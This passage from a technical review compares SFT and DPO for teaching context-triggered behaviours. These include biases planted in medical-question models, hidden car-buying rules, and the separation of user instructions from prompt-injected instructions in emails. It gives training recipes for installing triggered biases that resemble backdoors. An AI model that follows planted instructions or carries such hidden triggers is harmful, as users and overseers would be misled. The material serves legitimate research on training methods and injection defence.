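The merged model is the trained model at q = 1 and the base model at q = 0. With LoRA, merging multiplies the trained add-on by q. In one DPO model with the age bias, r was 72% before merging and 74% to 76% with q at 0.8 or 0.9, so the last fifth of the weight change had added nothing to the behaviour. At 0.6 and below, r fell below the threshold. The successful merged models kept an average of 0.921 of the base model's accuracy on age, compared with 0.875 for DPO alone. On race and gender, where DPO had lost little accuracy, merging changed it by less than 0.01.

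Only the DPO models were merged in the main results. Merging may help the SFT models more, since they had lost more accuracy and had trained at higher learning rates. If their weights also moved further than the behaviour required, scaling the change back by a fifth could recover much of the lost accuracy while barely weakening the behaviour.

### An SFT loss inside the DPO runs

The DPO runs minimised L_DPO + 0.5 × L_SFT, so the experiment compares SFT with a combination of both objectives. With these settings, the SFT term's gradient on the chosen answer's log-probability is twenty times as large as the preference loss's at the start of training. If the software averages the SFT term over tokens, it is four times as large for a five-token answer.

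The balance between the parts of the loss changes as the biased option becomes more likely. Suppose the biased option starts at a probability of 30%, one other option has the remaining 70%, and each option is a single token. The table shows how strongly each part of the loss raises the biased option's score.

| Probability of biased option | Push from SFT term | Push from preference loss |
|---|---|---|
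| 30% | 0.350 | 0.025 |
| 95% | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| 98% | 0.010 | 0.022 |

The gradient from the SFT term shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1, while the gradient from the preference loss keeps most of its strength because beta is only 0.05. In this example, the hybrid behaves like SFT until the model has almost fully learned the behaviour, and then like DPO.

Because optimisers such as Adam remove most of the difference in overall gradient scale, an early hybrid update should be similar to an SFT update at the same learning rate. But SFT and DPO rarely used the same rate. The SFT runs used at least 1e-4 and the DPO runs at most 1e-4, and on gender the highest DPO rate was half the lowest SFT rate. Some or all of DPO's advantage in accuracy could therefore come from smaller changes to the weights.

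Training with only the SFT term at the hybrid's learning rates would test how much the preference loss contributes. If SFT alone installed the biases at 5e-5 and preserved accuracy, the rejected answers would have contributed little. If it failed to install them, as the separate search ranges suggest it would, then the preference loss would be what made the lower learning rate sufficient. Wang and colleagues ran the opposite test, removing the SFT term and keeping the preference loss.

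### DPO without the likelihood term

This test used one model per setting and varied the weight on the added likelihood term. An answer counts as unreadable if no choice can be extracted from it.

| Bias | Weight | r | r_c | Unreadable answers | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0 | 17.3% | 15.0% | 43.3% | 1 of 12 |
| Age | 0.1 | 60.7% | 34.0% | 1.7% | 3 of 12 |
| Age | 0.5 | 62.7% | 33.7% | 0.5% | 2 of 12 |
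| Age | 1.0 | 61.2% | 36.5% | 0.3% | 2 of 12 |
| Race | 0 | 17.0% | 11.0% | 70.3% | 0 of 6 |
| Race | 0.5 | 64.7% | 26.0% | 1.7% | 5 of 6 |
| Gender | 0 | 68.0% | 8.3% | 18.0% | 1 of 6 |
| Gender | 0.5 | 85.7% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 6 of 6 |

Without the term, r on age and race fell below the base model's rate, because unreadable answers don't count as showing the behaviour. At learning rates of 5e-5 or more, models repeated a single token or stopped after a few words. At 1e-5 or 2e-5, fewer than 8% of answers were unreadable, but the models didn't learn the bias. Across the age settings, an average of 43.3% of answers were unreadable. Half of those settings used the lower rates, so nearly 80% of answers must have been unreadable at the higher ones.

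The collapse is consistent with likelihood displacement, since the chosen and rejected answers were short and nearly identical. On age, a likelihood term with a weight of 0.1 prevented the collapse about as well as one with a weight of 0.5, so a much smaller weight may be enough.

On race, some preference learning seems to have survived the collapse. Assuming unreadable answers were equally common on triggered and counterfactual questions, the biased option made up about 57% of readable answers with the trigger and 37% without it, compared with about 25% for the base model on both. On age, the same calculation gives 31% with the trigger, close to the base model's rate.

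The gender-bias runs failed in a different way, because the model learned the behaviour but also showed it in 8.3% of counterfactual cases. The likelihood term therefore improved both how well the model learned the behaviour and how well it restricted that behaviour to the intended condition. Leakage may have fallen because the term also trains the model on the correct answers to counterfactual questions.

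Wang and colleagues removed the SFT loss but kept beta and the learning rates they had chosen for the hybrid objective. DPO alone might have worked with a higher beta or a learning rate between 2e-5 and 5e-5, so these results don't show that DPO in general needs an SFT loss.

Adding chat data also prevented much of the damage. For DPO with chat data but no likelihood term, r averaged 60.2% on age, 51.0% on race and 79.0% on gender, and 10 of the 24 runs succeeded. SFT with the same proportion of chat data succeeded in 13 of 72 runs. This is the closest the study comes to comparing SFT with DPO that has no SFT loss, and it favours DPO, though the learning rates still differ and DPO had only one seed per setting.

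### A KL penalty for SFT

DPO's derivation starts from an objective that penalises distance from the reference model, so Wang and colleagues suspected that this tie to the base model explained the retained accuracy. They tested this by adding 0.1 × KL(p ‖ p_base), calculated over the tokens of the training answers, to the SFT loss. The table compares SFT with this added term to plain SFT and the hybrid DPO runs.

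| Bias | SFT successes | SFT + KL successes | SFT accuracy kept | SFT + KL accuracy kept | DPO accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.850 |
| Race | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.908 | 0.911 | 1.000 |
| Gender | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.841 | 0.832 | 0.958 |

They conclude that the penalty helps to install the bias but doesn't preserve accuracy, and that DPO's advantage is therefore not simply a KL effect. The evidence that the penalty helps with installation is weak. In the main experiment, plain SFT succeeded on age in 9 of 36 runs, the same 25% that SFT with the penalty achieved here. On race, plain SFT succeeded in 39% of runs, so its single success in six here may understate how well it works. The two sets of counts may not be strictly comparable, because the paper gives confidence intervals even where only one setting succeeded, which suggests that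 it combined several seeds.

The finding about accuracy is also uncertain. With only three successful settings for each bias, the confidence intervals for SFT with the penalty were ±0.235 on age, ±0.114 on race and ±0.146 on gender. On age and gender, these intervals include DPO's average, so the penalty could have closed the gap without the test showing it.

A coefficient of 0.1 is also small. Suppose that the base model gives the biased option 30% and that SFT trains towards it on every triggered case. The combined loss is lowest when

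log-odds of the biased option = log-odds under the base model + 1 / (0.1 × p)

where p is the option's probability. Solving this gives a p of about 99.99%, so the penalty still permits an almost certain biased answer. It also applies only to answers in the training data and does nothing directly to protect answers to other medical questions. A penalty measured on general medical questions, at several strengths, would be a better test of whether a tie to the base model preserves medical accuracy.

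Three explanations for DPO's better retention remain possible. Its lower learning rates may have changed the weights less. The rejected answers may have concentrated the training on the choice between two options, leaving other medical knowledge alone. Or the successful SFT models may have had a bias that was stronger, or that appeared more often without the trigger, than the DPO models did. The published results can't separate these explanations, and the results all come from one base model.

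### Retraining 80 published models

A second experiment removes the difference in learning rate for most of its models. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used SFT to train 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small open model, to follow hidden decision rules. In one group, the prompt lists ten attributes of a car, such as its year, price and interior, and the model answers yes or no when asked whether to buy it. The simplest rules depend on one attribute, such as "yes if the car is from 2010 or earlier", and the most complex combine four.

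Yes and no cases each made up between 40% and 60% of the cases under each rule, so a model that always gave the same answer would score at most 60%. Zhong and colleagues kept only models with more than 95% accuracy on new cars, which shows that the models had learned to use the context.

Wang and colleagues chose 80 of these rules, 20 for each number of attributes, and taught them to the same base model with DPO. They also required at least 95% accuracy. The table shows how many DPO models succeeded with the default settings (a beta of 0.1 and the original SFT runs' learning rate of 0.00002). It also shows scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, and the share of mathematics solutions for which a judge correctly identified whether the trained or base model wrote them.

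| Attributes in rule | DPO models that succeeded by default | MT-Bench, SFT | MT-Bench, DPO | Solutions identified, SFT | Solutions identified, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 77.5% | 53.0% |
| 2 | 19 of 20 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 76.6% | 54.8% |
| 3 | 17 of 20 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 7 of 20 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 76.0% | 57.6% |

The base model scored 7.5 on MT-Bench. A judge guessing at random would be right half the time. DPO stayed closer to the base model than SFT did at every level of complexity. In one example, a published SFT model wrote nothing when prompted to explain its decision.

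The first row is the most informative because all 20 of its DPO models had the same learning rate as their SFT counterparts, so a lower rate can't explain their better scores. For the 17 models that failed with the default settings, Wang and colleagues tried other values of beta and other learning rates, up to a rate of 0.0002.

The appendix lists every other training setting as unchanged: the optimiser, schedule, batch size, single epoch, 100,000 examples and all LoRA settings. It doesn't list an added likelihood term. If there was none, DPO taught these rules without any SFT loss, and the collapse in the medical experiment came from that experiment's settings or data.

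The two studies may also differ in whether they scored the prompts. Wang and colleagues scored only the completions, but Zhong and colleagues don't mention prompt masking in their published settings. If their SFT runs scored the prompts, most of the training was on writing car descriptions, because each description is dozens of tokens long and the answer is a single word. Training on 100,000 descriptions could damage a model's conversation and reasoning, however well SFT on the answers alone works.

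The two groups also handled failures differently. About one in ten SFT models fell short of 95% at the first attempt, and Zhong and colleagues retrained these with a new seed and the same settings. Wang and colleagues changed the settings when a DPO model fell short. They also designed the retraining to preserve the base model's abilities, which nobody had tried to do with the SFT models.

The fixed amount of training may have put SFT at a disadvantage. At 16 examples per batch, 100,000 examples give 6,250 updates, probably far more than a model needs to learn a rule about a single attribute. A fairer comparison would train new SFT models with masked prompts and stop both methods when they reach 95%.

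## Do the findings hold for other kinds of context?

In the medical questions and the car rules, the trigger is a plain fact in the prompt, such as a patient's age or a car's year. Other conditions are harder to recognise. A model may need to follow a document that contradicts what it learned in training, to obey its user but ignore an instruction inside a retrieved email, or to argue for an opinion that it wouldn't give by default. Researchers have tried both SFT and preference training on each of these. Preference training performed much better than SFT in one comparison, but that comparison has the least convincing SFT baseline.

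### Documents that contradict the model's memory

When a document contradicts what a model learned earlier, the model often repeats the answer it learned. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, trained four small models to follow the document instead. They built a test, ConFiQA, by replacing true names with false ones in descriptions of well-known people, works and places. One passage describes the Hindi film *Gully Boy* as American, and the question asks for the currency of the film's country of origin. A model that follows the passage should answer with the US dollar rather than the Indian rupee, which is the answer from memory.

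In each DPO pair, the chosen completion uses the passage to reach its answer, and the rejected one uses the true facts. The SFT baseline used only the chosen completions. Bi and colleagues also tested the model without fine-tuning, using a prompt that attributes the passage to Bob and asks for the answer in Bob's opinion. The table shows how often each model's answer agreed with the passage on questions about a single fact.

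| Model | Untrained | "Bob said" prompt | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

DPO gained 39 points on average, while SFT gained less than 1. The result was similar on edited passages from Natural Questions, a public collection of search queries. The DPO models followed these passages in 89% to 98% of cases, compared with 52% to 62% for the SFT models and 51% to 61% for the untrained models.

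Bi and colleagues conclude that SFT fails to generalise the aim of its training, but SFT's effect is so small that the model may hardly have trained. The target completions follow fixed sentence templates and always take their answer from the passage, so learning them should visibly change what a model writes. SFT on 2,000 examples was enough to instil the medical biases, yet here it changed Mistral-7B's score by a tenth of a point. The paper's account of its baselines gives the format of the SFT data but no learning rate or number of epochs. If SFT used a learning rate suited to DPO, such a small effect would not be surprising.

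The experiment also doesn't test whether the models learned when to follow a passage. Every pair favours the answer that follows the passage, so a model can fit the data by following any passage. Because the passages are false, the same change would count as a failure in Sun and Chow's test of misleading hints. Bi and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to check for side effects. With no document in the prompt, scores moved by at most 2.2 points. So the models kept their own knowledge when they had no document to follow, but we don't know how they would treat a document they ought to distrust.

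### The model's own reasoning

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, becomes part of the context it uses to predict the answer, but the answer may still depend very little on that reasoning. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to make their answers depend more on their reasoning.

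They used several scores for this dependence. For four of them, they altered the written reasoning and measured the change in the probability of the original answer. If the answer depends on the reasoning, cutting the reasoning short, adding a mistake or replacing the text with dots should lower that probability, while rewording the text should leave it unchanged. For the parametric score, they instead changed the model's weights to make it unlearn the knowledge behind one reasoning step at a time, and measured the share of steps for which the answer then changed.

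Sun, Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains of thought for each question. For a given score, DPO trained on the best chain as the chosen completion and the worst as the rejected one, while SFT trained on the chosen chain alone. Five scores, three models and two sets of multiple-choice questions gave 30 comparisons between the two losses. DPO improved the target score in 29 of them and SFT in 26. Across all the scores, including those not used to select the pairs, the average gain was 0.020 for DPO and 0.013 for SFT.

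They attribute the gap to the contrast between good and bad reasoning, which only DPO receives. The published results look less uniform when split by score. The table shows each run's average gain on the score it was trained for.

| Score used to choose the pairs | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short | +0.020 | +0.034 |
| Adding a mistake | −0.011 | +0.108 |
| Replacing the text with dots | +0.024 | +0.019 |
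| Rewording | +0.011 | +0.016 |
| Unlearning a step (parametric) | +0.044 | +0.037 |

DPO's lead comes almost entirely from the added-mistake score. Without it, the averages would be 0.027 for DPO and 0.025 for SFT. Three of SFT's four failures were also on that score. So the rejected chains seem to matter a great deal for one kind of dependence on the reasoning and hardly at all for the other four.

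This SFT baseline is more credible than the one in *Context-DPO* because it clearly changed the models. It raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, by an average of 7.8 points, compared with 6.3 for DPO. SFT may still have been at a disadvantage. The appendix lists a learning rate of 0.000005 for DPO but none for SFT. If SFT used the same rate, it was a twentieth of the lowest SFT rate tried in the hyperparameter search for the medical biases. The model also generated the chosen chains itself, so they were already fairly likely, and training on them had less to change than training on targets from another source.

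### The source of an instruction

Software often places emails, web pages and search results in a prompt for a model to process, and this text can contain instructions. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a developer instructs a model to summarise emails and never to act on requests inside them. One email contains a request to send a confirmation, and the model sends it. The trigger here is where a request appears, since the model should carry out a request from its user but only process the same request when it appears in the data.

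Zverev and colleagues measure this with 9,160 test items, each with a task, some data and a probe, which is a harmless request unrelated to the task. In one item, the task is to judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has almost certainly answered the probe. The researchers run every item twice, first with the probe among the instructions and then with it in the data, and calculate two scores:

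- utility = the share of items where the telltale word appears when the probe is among the instructions
- separation = of those items, the share where the word does not appear when the probe is in the data

Utility corresponds to r. Separation is close to 1 − r_c, but it counts only items where the model answered the probe in the instructions. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 probes when they appear in the instructions and 32 of those 80 when they appear in the data. Its utility is 80% and its separation is 60%. A second model answers 20 of the 100 probes in the instructions and 2 of those 20 in the data, so its utility is 20% and its separation is 90%. The second model has higher separation mainly because it ignores most requests wherever they appear.

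This matters for training because Zverev and colleagues found that common remedies, including fine-tuning, either did little to improve separation or reduced utility. We would expect a loss of utility from one-sided data, in which the model should ignore every extra request.

StruQ marks the block that holds the real instructions with reserved tokens, and uses SFT to train the model to follow only instructions inside that block. SecAlign trains on preference pairs whose prompts contain an instruction planted in the data. The chosen completion answers the user's instruction and the rejected one answers the planted instruction, so the model sees an example of the mistake, which StruQ's targets leave out. Comparing the two methods directly would not isolate the effect of the loss, because their training data also differ.

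### Requested perspectives

A developer may want a model to lean one way by default but still take the other side when a user asks. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tests whether a model can still do this after being trained towards one side. It uses 2,953 multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, covering six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each answer expresses one side, or pole, of its dimension, and neither is wrong.

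For every dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each pole, for a total of twelve runs per setting. They kept about half of the questions for testing, including all those about work and family. They measured the model's default as the share of these test questions on which the trained pole was the more likely answer when the prompt requested no perspective. To measure steerability, they described one pole in the prompt and told the model to answer accordingly, then did the same for the other pole. A question counted as steerable only if the requested answer was the more likely one both times. They averaged over both orders of the two answers so that a habit of choosing the first option didn't affect the result.

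In a third measure, recognition, the model gets nearly the same prompt but has to identify which answer expresses the described pole. This should distinguish a model that can't identify the requested answer from one that can identify it but doesn't give it.

The table shows what SFT did to Llama-3.1 and what happened when Dierking and colleagues then trained the same models to answer recognition questions about both poles. The last row gives a judge model's ratings, from 1 to 7, of how well free-text answers follow the requested perspective.

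| Measure | Untrained | After SFT towards one pole | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable questions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Questions recognised | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-text steerability | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

SFT almost eliminated steerability on multiple-choice questions, including those about work and family. It reduced steerability less in free text. When told to argue for the opposing pole, the trained models still leaned towards it on average, scoring 5.12, where 4 is neutral.

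An unconditional preference can produce this pattern without damaging the model's response to requests. Suppose that the log-odds of the trained pole are

u + v × s

where s is 1 if the prompt requests the trained pole, −1 if it requests the other one, and 0 if it requests neither. The untrained model has a u of 0 and a v of 3. Training on prompts without a request raises only u. At a u of 1, the model prefers the trained pole by default but still switches on request, because 1 − 3 is negative. At a u of 5, it chooses the trained pole 88% of the time even when the prompt requests the opposite. The question is no longer steerable, although v hasn't changed.

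The same habit could explain the fall in recognition. If the model picks the trained pole's answer whatever the prompt asks, it will do so on recognition questions too. Dierking and colleagues treat a recognition failure as a sign that the model can't tell which answer fits. But the free-text results and the recovery after only a small number of updates both suggest that much of the knowledge survived.

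A second experiment, on survey questions that divide American political and religious groups, also weakens the evidence for a link between the two measures. On the political questions, SFT towards one group lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%. Both measures started low, so they had less room to fall than in the main experiment.

### Objective or training pressure?

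Dierking and colleagues use the term "training pressure" for how hard a run pushes the model towards its target. They increase it by training for longer and, for DPO and reinforcement learning, by letting the model move further from the reference model. Their beta is the reciprocal of the usual one, so this report converts the values below to the usual convention, in which a higher beta keeps the model closer to the reference model.

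They trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO at four values of beta, from 0.05 to 2, for three epochs each. The trained pole became the default on nearly every question at all four values, but steerability stayed above 80% at a beta of 2 and fell below 25% at 0.05.

DPO's gradient weight may explain this. At a beta of 2, the weight falls to 0.1 once the margin reaches about 1.1 nats, whereas at 0.05 the margin has to reach 44 nats. A small margin is enough to change which answer is more likely by default, and a request can still outweigh it, but if the margin is very large, the request has little effect. Developers who train a default with DPO can therefore limit the damage to steerability by raising beta. SFT has no equivalent setting. Stopping early should have a similar effect, but Llama-3.1's steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 updates.

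GPT-4.1 mini is the only model that received both SFT and DPO, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The runs used the same training questions and number of epochs, but SFT used a learning-rate multiplier of 2 and DPO used 1. OpenAI ran the training and does not disclose the optimiser. Each setting also had only one run per pole of each dimension, so we can't tell how much the results would vary with the seed.

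Reinforcement learning allows a closer comparison with SFT, because both used Llama-3.1 with the same learning rate, one question per update and three epochs. A reward model, trained on preferences for one pole, scored the two answers. With the loosest tie to the reference, reinforcement learning and SFT moved the free-text default about equally far towards the trained pole, to 6.16 and 6.09 on the seven-point scale. Steerability fell from 6.28 before training to 5.38 with reinforcement learning and 5.85 with SFT, so the preference-based method reduced it about twice as much for about the same change in the default. This comparison is less reliable because the judge rejected a third of the free-text answers from these reinforcement-learning runs as malformed.

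In the reinforcement-learning runs, the effect of beta depended on the type of test. On multiple-choice questions, as with DPO, steerability fell faster at lower values of beta, which tie the model less closely to the reference model. In free text, steerability fell with longer training at every value of beta, and some of the runs with the highest beta ended up the least steerable. "Pressure" therefore isn't a single quantity that predicts the loss of steerability on every test.

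Disagreement in the preference data gave limited protection against the trained pole becoming the default. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the preferences, this still happened on 93% of questions under the loosest tie, compared with 92% when the preferences were unanimous. The reward model had learned the majority preference and applied it almost everywhere. Only a near-even split of 55 to 45 lowered the figure, to 70%.

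The recognition experiment is the best evidence about the cause. SFT removed steerability when every example favoured one pole and restored it when the examples required attention to both poles. The restoring runs added training, so the amount of training can't be the whole explanation. The behaviour rewarded by the data mattered more than the choice of loss function. The similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts may explain part of the recovery, but the recovery also carried over to free-text answers, which were not part of the training.

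### The comparisons side by side

The table lists only experiments that applied SFT and a preference-based method to the same models.

| Task | Base models | Kept the same | Also differed or unknown | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a document that contradicts memory (Bi and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B | Source of the faithful completions | SFT's learning rate and epochs | DPO gained 39 points, SFT under 1 |
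| Make answers depend on written reasoning (Sun, Wang and colleagues) | Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Questions and chosen reasoning | SFT's learning rate | DPO far ahead on one score, about level on four |
| Take a requested perspective, DPO (Dierking and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 mini | Questions, target answers, epochs | Learning-rate multiplier | Both reduced steerability; DPO's loss depended on beta |
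| Take a requested perspective, reinforcement learning (Dierking and colleagues) | Llama-3.1 | Questions, learning rate, epochs | Reward model in place of target answers | SFT kept more free-text steerability |

None of these experiments changed only the loss. DPO always used rejected completions that SFT did not, and the reinforcement-learning runs replaced the target answers with a learned reward. Other experiments changed the data more deliberately, with cropped images in mDPO and balanced dialogues in persuasion training. The clinical DPO runs also included an SFT loss.

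The tasks also require different behaviour. In the first two, the model does better by relying more on the text in the prompt, whatever that text contains, so it can succeed after training on a one-sided dataset. To take a requested perspective or separate instructions from data, the model must respond to the same text in two ways. DPO's only large wins are on the first two tasks, so these wins are poor evidence that it is better at teaching context-dependent behaviour.
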